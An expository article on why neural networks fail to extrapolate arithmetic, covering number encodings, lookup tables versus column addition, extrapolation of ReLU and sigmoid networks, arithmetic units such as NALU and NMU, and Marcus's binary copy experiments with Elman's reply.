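# Why neural networks generalise poorly on arithmetic: number encodings, lookup tables and failure beyond the trained range

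## How numbers are given to a network, and what counts as generalising

A neural network is a program that computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the answers fit a collection of examples. To learn addition, a network receives sums with their answers, such as 12 + 7 = 19 and 40 + 25 = 65. Any rule it follows must come from these examples, because nobody programs one in. Networks trained this way often answer well on operands (the numbers an operation acts on, such as 12 and 7) like those in training, and badly on operands that are larger, longer or simply absent from the examples. The reasons depend a good deal on how numbers are given to the network and on what kind of new number the test contains.

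### Weights, error and gradient descent

The working parts of a network are units in successive layers, and each unit holds one number, its activation. To find a unit's activation, the program multiplies every activation in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write this as

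a_i = f( Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i )

where w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i and b_i is the bias of unit i. Two common choices for f are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. Without f, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

Training starts from random weights. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and takes the squared difference as the error. Since the error depends on the weights, calculus gives a slope for each weight, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope:

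new weight = old weight − η × slope

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) describes the procedure as assigning blame: each weight changes in proportion to its share of the error. That share has a simple form, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derive with the chain rule. It is the error at the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. If the sending unit was at 0 the product is 0, so an input unit that no training example switches on keeps its random starting weights.

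A single unit with two inputs, no bias and no nonlinear function illustrates this. If both weights start at 0.5, its output for 3 + 4 is 3.5, half the right answer. The slopes are 2 × (3.5 − 7) × 3 = −21 and 2 × (3.5 − 7) × 4 = −28, so with η at 0.01 the weights become 0.71 and 0.78 and the output rises to 5.25. Repeating the step on the same sum brings the weights to 0.92 and 1.06, which give 7 for 3 + 4 but 11.32 for 10 + 2. Addition needs both weights to be exactly 1, and training on one example does not ensure that.

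### Transformers

Language models, and most recent networks for digit-by-digit arithmetic, are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and each token has its own learned vector. In the central operation, attention, the network computes a query vector at each position, compares it with a key vector from every position it may look at, and uses the resulting scores as weights in a sum of value vectors. The position that produces an answer digit can therefore draw on operand digits some distance away. Attention alone ignores order. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, point out that the model would then treat a sentence as a bag of words, and by the same reasoning 12 and 21 would look the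 same. A position encoding supplies each token's position, in the original design as a vector added to the token's own. A learned position encoding is a table with a fixed number of rows, so it has a maximum length, whereas the sine and cosine formula of Vaswani and colleagues can be computed for any position. The network produces its output one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next, so it writes a sum in ordinary notation from the leftmost digit.

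### The number 13 in four encodings

An encoding is the rule that turns a number into the values or symbols a network receives. The examples below show how four encodings represent 13.

| Encoding | What the network receives for 13 | Numbers it has room for |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | one unit at 13, or at 13/31 ≈ 0.42 after rescaling | any, in principle |
| Binary, five units | 0 1 1 0 1 (that is, 8 + 4 + 1) | 0 to 31 |
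| Unit vector, 32 units | the unit for 13 at 1, the other 31 units at 0 | 0 to 31 |
| Digit string | the symbol 1, then the symbol 3 | any length the network accepts |

A scalar encoding preserves size and order, so 13 is next to 14 and far from 30, and the same weight acts on every number. But it doesn't represent the digits, and nothing about an activation of 0.42 shows that 13 is odd. Rescaling also reduces precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, the numbers 0 to 31 are about 0.03 apart, while a million numbers are a millionth apart. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) list nine properties that a good encoding for a language model should have, including a unique code for each value, a geometry that follows order and distance, and arithmetic that a network can learn. They say that xVal, which scales one learned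 vector by the number's value, has the right geometry, but that it has to squeeze all inputs between −5 and 5, which leaves too little room for numbers of very different sizes.

Binary encoding uses one unit per binary digit, so n units cover 2^n numbers. The last unit shows whether a number is odd. Size is harder to read from the code, because 13 (01101) and 29 (11101) differ in only one unit although they are 16 apart, while the neighbours 15 (01111) and 16 (10000) differ in all five. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) describes the overlap between codes as a possible drawback, since 2 and 3, for instance, share their leading digit and so are entangled as features. But the overlap may also help, because a number missing from training still uses units that other numbers may have trained.

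With a unit vector, or one-hot vector, every number has its own input unit and exactly one unit is on at a time. In the first layer, the network can therefore learn anything about 13 without disturbing what it has learned about 14. However, the encoding contains no order. Any two numbers are the same distance apart, √2, so 14 is no closer to 13 than 30 is. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) gives an algebraic version of this point for letters, where exchanging two symbols only permutes the entries of the vector. Shuffling the labels on the 32 units would give a network that starts from random weights the same kind of learning problem, so it can learn that 14 follows 13 only from the training sums.

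Digit strings restore place value, but the network has to work it out from each digit's position. The 1 in 13 means ten only because of where it stands. The digits also need an encoding, and *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) considers two: unit vectors that make all digits equally different, and vectors in which nearby digits resemble each other. A transformer's token lookup amounts to multiplying a unit vector by a table of learned vectors, so a digit string enters it as a sequence of unit vectors, one per token. The number of digits in a token varies by model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.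 In those newer models 13 is a single token, which hides the 1 and the 3 just as encoding the whole number as a unit vector does.

### Four tests

Generalisation in arithmetic can mean several things. Suppose a network is trained on sums of operands up to 49. The mildest test uses an unseen pair, such as 12 + 7 when training omitted that sum but included 12 + 30 and 41 + 7. An unseen-number test is stricter, using 13 + 7 when training included 12 and 14 but never 13 as an operand. Magnitude generalisation means handling an operand larger than any in training but with no more digits, as in 62 + 7. Length generalisation means handling operands with more digits than any in training, as in 201 + 760.

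The usual terms are coarser. *Can Neural Networks Do Arithmetic?* (Testolin, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "interpolation" for tests on held-out values within the training range and "extrapolation" for tests on values outside it. A held-out value could be a new pair of numbers or a new number, and the difference matters a great deal when numbers are encoded as unit vectors. *Learning Execution through Neural Code Fusion* (2019) has a design that separates new numbers within the training range from new numbers beyond it. The task is to predict whether a program loop with limit k will continue or stop. Training uses k = 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 37, and the test uses every k from 1 to 80, so a limit of 5 falls in a gap between training values and a limit of 60 lies beyond them all.

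Test sums can also be longer than training sums without containing larger numbers. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) writes training sums in the form 49+07 and some test sums in the form 049+007. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) makes a related distinction between longer inputs and inputs that contain unfamiliar symbols. The order of difficulty from pairs to longer strings is therefore only rough, and it can change with the encoding. Some encodings also rule out certain tests. Five binary units cannot represent 40, so a network that uses them cannot be tested on 40 + 7, and a network that receives each number as a scalar cannot be tested on longer strings.

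### Lookup tables and column addition

A lookup table stores a separate answer for each possible input and has no rule linking the entries. A table for two operands from 0 to 99 needs 10,000 entries, and one for two operands of up to ten digits needs 10^20. If an entry is missing, the table has no answer for that input, however many neighbouring inputs it covers.

Column addition, the method taught in school, works from right to left. In each column it adds the two digits a and b and the carry c from the previous column, which is 0 or 1, to get s = a + b + c. It writes down the last digit of s and carries 1 if s is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. For 289 + 173, the ones column gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens column gives 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, so the digit is 6 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 462. The same step works for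 every column, however long the numbers are.

This algorithm still contains a table, with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. It can add numbers of any length because it applies the same table to every column. Marcus (2003), a cognitive scientist, describes rules of this kind as relations between variables, such as "total cost equals item cost times number ordered", which hold whatever the values are. A network might instead learn something between such a rule and a full lookup table, with one set of 200 entries for the ones column and a separate set for the tens column. It would then add any pair of two-digit numbers correctly but have nothing to apply to the hundreds column.

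Carries make the columns depend on one another. In 9999 + 1, adding 1 to the last digit changes every digit. This is awkward for a language model, which normally writes digits from left to right, while carries move from right to left. Kreitner and colleagues mention this mismatch as the motive for several attempts to reorder or reformat the digits.

Column addition also explains why a good score on unseen pairs is weak evidence that a network has learned the general algorithm. If a random fifth of the 10,000 two-digit sums is withheld, all 200 column cases will almost certainly remain in training, because each occurs in at least 45 sums. Shintani confirms this with a simple program that collects the column cases from the training sums and reassembles them. It gets every withheld sum right under a random split, but fails when the split removes a whole class of cases, such as certain pairs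 of ones digits. Passing the unseen-pair test rules out a bare table of whole sums, but the network could still have the general algorithm, two column tables tied to their positions or, with scalar inputs, a smooth surface fitted between neighbouring examples. These give different answers for bigger or longer numbers.

No amount of data from inside the trained range can determine by itself which rule is correct outside it. For example, a rule that adds operands below 100 and returns 0 for everything else fits every two-digit sum perfectly. The *Limitations* section of the online textbook at artint.info connects this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that any two predictors perform equally well outside the training set, on average, across all the functions that agree with the data. A learner therefore needs something besides the data to favour one rule over another, and in a neural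 network this preference comes from the architecture, the encoding and the training procedure.

### Exact match and per-digit accuracy

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every digit is correct. Per-digit accuracy gives credit for each correct digit, so the two scores can differ widely for the same output. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a task called "digit add", which is addition without the carries. In its example, 12345 and 34567 give 46802, while the true sum is 46912. A model that ignored carries would therefore get three of the five digits right but score zero on exact match.

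The gap between per-digit and whole-answer accuracy widens as answers get longer. If each digit were right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a twenty-digit answer would be fully correct only 36% of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, since one missed carry can spoil a run of digits. Per-digit scores also depend on how they are calculated. Yang and colleagues line up whole numbers from the right and treat missing digits as errors, whereas Shintani's token accuracy supplies the correct earlier characters before each prediction, so an early mistake cannot spread. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses the argument that sudden jumps in arithmetic ability result from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth under partial credit, but questions whether partial credit measures arithmetic proficiency at all. The doubt seems fair for addition,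 since a sum with one wrong digit in the millions place is still wrong. Partial credit is more useful for finding where the error arose.

### Representation, data or gradient descent

A network can fail outside its training range because of what it can represent, which examples it was trained on, or which solutions gradient descent tends to find. The single unit with two weights can fail for any of these reasons. It fails for the first if we put a sigmoid on its output and rescale the answers so that 200 corresponds to 1. No choice of weights will then produce the answer to 150 + 150, because the output cannot exceed 1, and more examples would not help.

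Without the sigmoid, the correct weights exist, but the single example 3 + 4 = 7 is not enough to determine them, because it fits every pair of weights for which 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 7. Adding 10 + 2 = 12 leaves only w₁ = w₂ = 1. Gradient descent also contributes to this failure. It arrived at 0.92 and 1.06 because, on the line of weights that fit 3 + 4 = 7, that is the point nearest to the start at 0.5 and 0.5. Most other starts would have given a different wrong answer to 10 + 2, but a start at 1 and 1 would have given the right one.

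Training can also fail to find a rule even when the network can represent it and the data determine it. For example, if the unit has a ReLU and both weights start at −0.5, every pair of positive inputs gives an output of 0 and a gradient of 0, so the weights never change, however many correct sums the training set contains. A failed test therefore shows that training did not find the rule, but not whether the network could represent it or whether the data determined it. Showing that the network can represent the rule requires finding weights that implement it.

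## A number as a single value: networks that copy only within the trained range

Copying a number from input to output is about the easiest task to give a network with scalar encoding. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, used this task to test whether ordinary networks generalise to numbers outside the trained range, and most failed badly.

### Copying one number

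Each network had one input, three hidden layers of eight units, and an output that was a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Trask and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 steps to copy numbers between −5 and 5. They varied only the activation function f, and trained 100 networks for each choice to average out the effect of random starting weights. The networks copied well within the trained range, but on numbers from −20 to 20, the error rose steeply on both sides of it. A harsher test used every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000, where a network that always answered 0 would have a mean error of about 500.

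| Activation function | Shape | Mean error, −1,000 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU6 (a ReLU with a ceiling of 6) | flat at both ends | 494.59 |
| Tanh (like the sigmoid, but from −1 to 1) | flat at both ends | 493.65 |
| Sigmoid | flat at both ends | 493.15 |
| ReLU | flat, then a straight slope | 83.63 |
| PReLU (a ReLU with a learned slope below 0) | two straight slopes | 14.66 |
| None | one straight line | under 0.0001 |

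A network that copied correctly between −5 and 5, but answered 5 for anything larger and −5 for anything smaller, would score about 495. The tanh and sigmoid networks did almost exactly this, and their scores are consistent with outputs that level off at around 7. A straight line with a slope wrong by 17% would match the ReLU score, but that score is an average over 100 networks, which may include some with good slopes and others with very bad ones.

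The ReLU networks could have copied any number exactly, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) requires only two units per layer and each layer had eight. But a function made of line segments with slightly different slopes also copies numbers well between −5 and 5. Training included no numbers outside that range, so a wrong slope there did not increase the training loss.

Tanh networks have bounded outputs, so they cannot copy every number. They can still cover any range chosen in advance, because tanh is nearly straight close to 0: shrink the number, pass it through, and enlarge the result. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a neat version with two units,

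F(u) = (8 tanh(su) − tanh(2su)) / 6s

whose error is at most (8/15)s⁴|u|⁵. With s at 0.0001, it copies whole numbers up to 1,000 to within about 0.05, so rounding recovers them. The price is output weights in the thousands, and examples between −5 and 5 give training little reason to go looking for those.

### Flat tails and straight tails

A sigmoid unit with weight 1 and no bias returns 0.99995 for an input of 10 and practically 1 for an input of 1,000, so the next layer receives almost the same value for both. Once every unit in the first layer has flattened out, the later layers receive almost the same values however much larger the input gets, and the network's output practically stops changing.

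A ReLU unit behaves differently because its output is either zero or a linear function of its input. As the number fed to the network grows, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at most once, and after the last switch each unit's output follows a straight line. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the network's output must eventually follow a straight line too.

"Eventually" could still mean very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a sharper result about trained networks with one hidden layer. Take any direction v from the origin and go a distance t along it. As t grows,

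f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v h

for every further step h, where β_v is a constant slope for that direction. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but networks of ordinary width and depth behaved the same way in experiments. Just outside the training data, a straight line already accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their outputs.

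Outside the training range, a ReLU network's output can follow a straight line but still have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training examples and they cover every direction from the origin. Trask and colleagues trained their ReLU networks on numbers from −5 to 5, which cover both directions on a line, but the networks still failed to copy numbers accurately outside that range. This is probably because the theorem assumes infinite width and unlimited data, while these networks had eight units per layer and trained for 10,000 steps.

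### x times y

Straight tails are fatal for multiplication. Suppose a network has learned x times y for operands from 0 to 10, and consider only the cases where both operands equal t, so that the right answer is t². Let the network follow this curve with straight pieces half a unit wide that touch it at both ends. Its largest error between 0 and 10 is then 0.0625, and rounding gives the right product for every whole number. The last piece runs from 90.25 at 9.5 to 100 at 10, which is a slope of 19.5. Beyond 10 there are no more bends, so for 100 × 100 the network returns

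100 + 19.5 × 90 = 1,855

when the answer is 10,000. Finer pieces barely help. As they shrink, the last slope approaches 20 and the answer approaches 1,900.

Trained networks show much the same behaviour. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. They expect a ReLU network to continue as roughly 6x − 9, the tangent at 3. Their sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. More data helped only inside the range. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut a small ReLU network's error there from 0.399 to 0.052. When the target was |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, a ReLU network extrapolated almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the failure on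 x² comes from the shape of the function rather than a general weakness of training.

### Periodic functions

Networks that take a number as a single value also fail to extend periodic functions beyond the trained range, because their output there continues as a straight line or a plateau instead of repeating. This matters for arithmetic because many properties of whole numbers are periodic. For instance, whole numbers alternate between odd and even.

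Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on sin(x) from −π to π. Its error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% from π to 3π, on a scale where always answering 0 scores 100%. When they gave the same network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs, the error outside the range fell to 0.3%. They also point out that data from the training range could not determine how the function continues beyond it, since a degree-nine polynomial stays within about 1.1% of the sine inside the range but diverges from it outside.

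One repair is to use periodic activation functions. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proposes Snake, which adds a squared sine to x, and reports that a network using it found the right frequency for sin(x) and continued the wave. The repair looks fragile, because in the experiments of *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), Snake networks often pushed the frequency as high as it would go and missed the correct solution. According to *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks*, sine units with an added penalty on the weights can continue a signal for more than 100 periods. Another approach is to encode the input differently, for example as binary digits, as in *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025).

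### Sums, comparisons and exact weights

Addition can avoid this problem because x + y is linear. One unit with no activation function and two weights of 1 adds numbers of any size. Networks with ReLU units can also do well. In the appendix to Trask and colleagues' paper, plain ReLU networks had 0.0% of an untrained network's squared error on sums outside the training range, and 14.5% on differences. The main comparison used ReLU6 networks as the baseline for sums, and these had 42.6% of the untrained network's error, but ReLU6 units cannot output more than 6.

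Comparison is easier still. A unit with weights 1 and −1 computes x − y, and the sign shows which number is larger. Small errors in the weights rarely matter. With weights of 1 and −0.99, the unit wrongly ranks 100 above 101, because 100 − 99.99 is positive, but it correctly ranks 110 above 100 and 110,000 above 100,000. Flattening does no harm either. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) describes the Neural Status Register, a comparison unit that passes the scaled difference through a tanh. The output flattens near 1 or −1, but its sign still shows which number is larger.

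An exact sum requires more precise weights. With both weights at 1.001, the unit returns 19.019 for 12 + 7, which rounds to 19. But the error grows with the sum, and rounding starts to fail at 500, where the error reaches 0.5. With weights of 1.00001, rounding starts to fail at 50,000. The gradient also shrinks as the weights approach 1, so training corrects them in ever smaller steps.

Storing a long number as a single value also limits precision, even if the network's weights are perfect. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Around five billion, neighbouring values are 512 apart, so a ten-digit sum comes out with its last digits wrong. Rescaling the inputs doesn't help, because the format still keeps only 24 binary digits. The 64-bit format raises the limit to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵,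 while a 16-bit format used to save memory represents every whole number only up to 2,048.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask and colleagues responded to the copying failures with a layer that has arithmetic in its formulas, the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit (NALU). It takes a vector of numbers x and computes

W = tanh(Ŵ) ⊙ σ(M̂)

a = Wx

m = exp(W log(|x| + ε))

g = σ(Gx)

y = g ⊙ a + (1 − g) ⊙ m

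where σ is the sigmoid, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and training adjusts Ŵ, M̂ and G. The first line pushes every weight in W towards −1, 0 or 1. The second line then adds, ignores or subtracts inputs. The third does the same with logarithms, which turns addition into multiplication: for 3 and 4 with weights of 1, it gives exp(log 3 + log 4) = 12. A weight of −1 divides. The small constant ε prevents the logarithm of 0, and the gate g chooses between the two results.

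The main test gave the network a list of 100 numbers. The target was an operation on a and b, the sums of two fixed stretches of the list, so the network also had to learn which inputs mattered. Outside the trained range, the NALU's error was 0.0% of an untrained network's on sums, differences and products, and 0.7% on quotients. For plain ReLU networks, the error on products was 5.0% of an untrained network's. An untrained network is usually far off, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean a correct product.

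*Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance* (Madsen and Johansen, 2019) scores each run as a pass or a fail. A run passes only if its error outside the trained range is below that of a nearly perfect solution whose weights are off by 0.00001. Madsen and Johansen trained on inputs from 1 to 2, tested on 2 to 6, and repeated each experiment from 100 sets of starting weights. The NALU passed in 14% of addition runs, 14% of subtraction runs and no multiplication or division runs. They don't think this contradicts the original results, which concerned what the unit can learn, because they measured how often it does so.

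One fault is that the gate depends on the input. In an example that Mistry and colleagues repeat, the gate is at 0.99 for the inputs 2 and 2, which correctly selects addition. For −2 and −2, Gx changes sign and the gate drops to 0.01. The output is then almost entirely the product, which the unit computes using a logarithm that discards signs, so it returns about 3.9 instead of the correct sum, −4.

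### The Neural Addition Unit and the Neural Multiplication Unit

Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, dropped the gate, the logarithm and division. Their Neural Addition Unit (NAU) is a linear layer,

a = Σ_i W_i x_i

with weights clamped between −1 and 1. Their Neural Multiplication Unit (NMU) computes

m = Π_i (W_i x_i + 1 − W_i)

with weights between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 puts x_i into the product and a weight of 0 puts in a harmless 1, so the inputs 3, 4 and 5 with weights 1, 1 and 0 give 3 × 4 × 1 = 12. Negative inputs keep their sign. A penalty pushes the weights towards whole values, but only after a warm-up period, since each weight must first find the right side of one half.

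The shares of successful runs on the same task, with 100 starts each, were as follows. A dash marks an operation the unit was not designed to perform.

| Layer | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no constraints | 100% | 7% | – |
| NALU | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| NALU's multiplying part alone | – | – | 31% |
| NAU | 100% | 100% | – |
| NMU (after a NAU) | – | – | 98% |

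The improvement depends on someone having picked the right unit. When Madsen and Johansen put a gate between the NAU and the NMU, success fell to 37% on addition and 62% on multiplication. The gate settled on one unit almost at random, and the other no longer received a gradient that could correct a mistake.

Mistry and colleagues compared the units on a simpler task with two inputs, using nine training ranges and 25 starts per range. The NAU succeeded every time. The NMU had trouble with two negative ranges, and no unit succeeded at division on all nine. When they added eight irrelevant inputs, the NAU began to fail at addition on the range from 1.1 to 1.2. My arithmetic suggests this is because, when all ten inputs are so close together, a weight of 0.2 on each gives nearly the same total as a weight of 1 on the right two. *Neural Power Units* (2020) likewise found that the NALU extrapolated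 poorly, and that the NMU was best at products but could not learn quotients or square roots.

### What the designer supplies

The NMU has multiplication built in, and training only selects which inputs to multiply. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with the activation function x², which let a two-layer network extrapolate quadratic functions well. Units with this activation can also multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. A four-layer network of the same units failed, since squaring squares produces higher powers. Rocha and colleagues argue that in all known fixes, a person builds in the structure that training did not find.

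Transforming the data to make a relationship linear may help a network very little if the network is not also restricted to linear functions. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns this curve into a straight line. A linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%, but an ordinary network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, only slightly below the 85.1% it had without them.

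The best scores come from setting almost everything before training. Curry (2025), in *The Domain Mixed Unit*, reports success in all 900 runs across the four operations and nine ranges of the benchmark by Mistry and colleagues. But Curry fixed the operand weights in advance, at 1 and 1 for addition and multiplication and at 1 and −1 for subtraction and division, so the unit only had to learn whether to use ordinary numbers or logarithms. It converged far less often when it also had to learn the operand weights.

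## A number as binary digits: the network that copies even numbers but not odd ones

Binary encoding spreads a number over several input units, each with its own weights. Whether a network can handle a new number then depends more on which units the number switches on than on its size. Gary Marcus showed this with copying, the same easy task that most of the single-value networks failed at.

### Copying even numbers

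In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy every one, but a network trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and the order of the examples, and the result stayed the same.

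*Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's later book *The Algebraic Mind*, reduces the task to four digits.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 | ? |

People usually answer 1111. A network with three hidden units generally answered 1110. (One sentence in the chapter describes the last output column as always 1, but this is a slip, since the table and the rest of the argument have it at 0.)

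In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus recalls that networks trained on numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12 also correctly copied some even numbers outside the training set, such as 6 and 14, but returned 14 for 15. They failed on all odd numbers, including those between two trained numbers. A network with scalar encoding would have little trouble with 7 after training on 6 and 8.

Marcus therefore defines the "training space" by a number's digits instead of its size. A number lies inside it if each of its digits appeared in the same position somewhere in training. This is a weak condition. Training on just 0000 and 1111 puts all sixteen four-digit binary numbers inside the space, but a network could fit those two examples by copying the first digit into every position, and it would then return 1111 for 1010.

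### Why the last digit stays at 0

For an output unit i with a sigmoid, gradient descent changes the weight from unit j by

Δw_ij = η (t_i − a_i) a_i (1 − a_i) a_j

where t_i is the right answer for that output and a_i is what the network returned. Marcus draws two conclusions from this equation.

The change in a weight is proportional to a_j, so the weights from an input unit whose digit is always 0 stay at their starting values. Marcus calls this input independence. The equation also doesn't include any other output unit's answer or error, so each output unit learns its incoming weights separately. Marcus calls this output independence. Training three output units to copy their digits therefore doesn't help the fourth learn to copy its own.

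The result is easy to follow in a network without hidden units or nonlinear functions. Suppose its weights start near 0.1 and it trains on all eight even numbers from 0 to 14. Each of the first three outputs learns a weight of 1 from its own digit and 0 from the other two of the first three digits. The last output's target is always 0, so its weights from the first three digits fall to 0. The last input digit is also always 0 in training, so all four weights from it stay near 0.1. For 1111, the network returns about 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.1, which rounds to 1110.

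Adding hidden units doesn't remove the problem. The outputs share the weights into the hidden layer, so training one output affects the others. But each output has its own weights from the hidden units, and the last output's weights have been trained only with a target of 0.

The answer 1110 also fits the training data, as Marcus accepts, because the last digit was never 1 in training. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) generalises this. If some digits keep a fixed value throughout training, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data is the true function with those values filled in. For copying, the true last output is x₄, and filling in x₄ = 0 leaves the constant 0.

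Copying looks simpler to people because they match each input position with an output position. A fully connected network has no such pairing. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that inputs and outputs are distinct spaces even when they have the same number of units, so there need not be a single, obvious identity function between them. Shuffling the output units would leave the problem equally hard for the network, but few people would still call it copying.

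### Four ways to make the copy task work

In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with five-digit numbers and found four changes that solve the problem. The table gives the squared errors for a plain linear layer and for each change.

| Network | What it adds | Error on even numbers | Error on odd numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain linear layer | nothing | 0.000008 | 0.99 |
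| Flipped digits | represents 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |
| Orthogonal weights | preserves lengths and angles | 0.00013 | 0.00004 |
| Convolution | uses the same weights at every position | 0.00017 | 0.00003 |
| Projection | turns the digits into a single value | 0.000005 | 0.000008 |

An error of 0.99 is about what one completely wrong digit would produce if the score adds up the errors of all five.

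Mitchell and colleagues call the flip "at best a cheap hack". It works because the last input is now always 1, so its weight receives a gradient. The target for the last output is also always 1, and because the network has no biases, only the weight from the last digit can supply this constant. That weight rises to 1, the correct value for copying. With a bias, the network could split the constant between the bias and the weight. If each were 0.5, the last output for an odd number would be 0.5 instead of 0. Two fixed digits would cause the same problem, because the constant could be split between their weights.

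The orthogonal network solves the task by elimination. Once four inputs each lead to their own output, the weights leaving the fifth input must have length 1 and be at right angles to the weights leaving the other four. The fifth input's only nonzero weight is therefore 1 or −1, leading to the fifth output, and the network removes the sign by taking absolute values at the end. This method also fails when two digits are fixed, because the network could mix them and still preserve lengths and angles.

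Convolution lets the fixed last digit use weights learned at the others, and several later networks for arithmetic also share one rule across all bits. The projection multiplies the digits by powers of two and adds them up, so the network only has to copy a single value with a linear function. Mitchell and colleagues consider this the most practical solution, although it avoids the original difficulty. Marcus grants in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that people can devise any number of fixes for this task, but says it was only meant as a simple example of a wider problem. The fixes support the diagnosis, since each supplies information about the last digit that the training examples lack.

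### A digit that the network already knows

Marcus tested whether the network in the copy experiment failed because its last input unit had never been on during training. He used a network that could either copy a number or invert it, turning every 0 into 1 and every 1 into 0, depending on an extra input. Training included inversion for all sixteen four-digit binary numbers, but copying only for the eight that end in 0. The last input unit was therefore on in half of the inversion examples, but the network still failed to copy 1111.

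For the last output, the training data come down to three cases:

- When inverting, a last digit of 0 gives 1.
- When inverting, a last digit of 1 gives 0.
- When copying, a last digit of 0 gives 0.

Returning 1 only when inverting a 0 is a very simple rule that fits all three cases. It wrongly gives 0 for the missing case, copying a 1. The correct rule must also return 1 in that case, but no training example requires this. The other three outputs have examples of all four cases, but because of output independence, what the network learns from them does not carry over to the last output.

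In the 1998 paper, Marcus first trained a ten-digit network to copy all numbers, both odd and even, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers, so that 11010 would become 01011. The network did not extend the reversal to odd numbers. So a digit has to take both values in the examples of the operation being learned, not just elsewhere in training.

### Elman's reply

Jeff Elman, whose language network was among those Marcus had criticised, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (Elman, 1998). He distinguishes two possible meanings of "generalising outside the training space". A network might meet a familiar item in a new role, such as a noun it has seen only as a subject and now sees as an object. Or it might meet a kind of feature that it has never perceived. Elman says that Marcus's networks fail only in the second sense,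 and that animals do too. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them, and Japanese speakers have trouble telling r from l.

Elman illustrated the first sense with a simulation in which a network learned to predict the next word in 1,000 sentences. "Boy" never appeared as a direct object in these sentences. After 10,000 training steps, the network still treated "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to", because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob".

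Marcus answered that the simulation involved a different type of function. Many words can follow "talks to", so the network only has to place "boy" in a known class. In copying, every input has its own output, so the network can't get the answer for a new input from a class of earlier ones. The copy-or-invert experiment also weakens the comparison with cats, since that network had plenty of training on the last digit.

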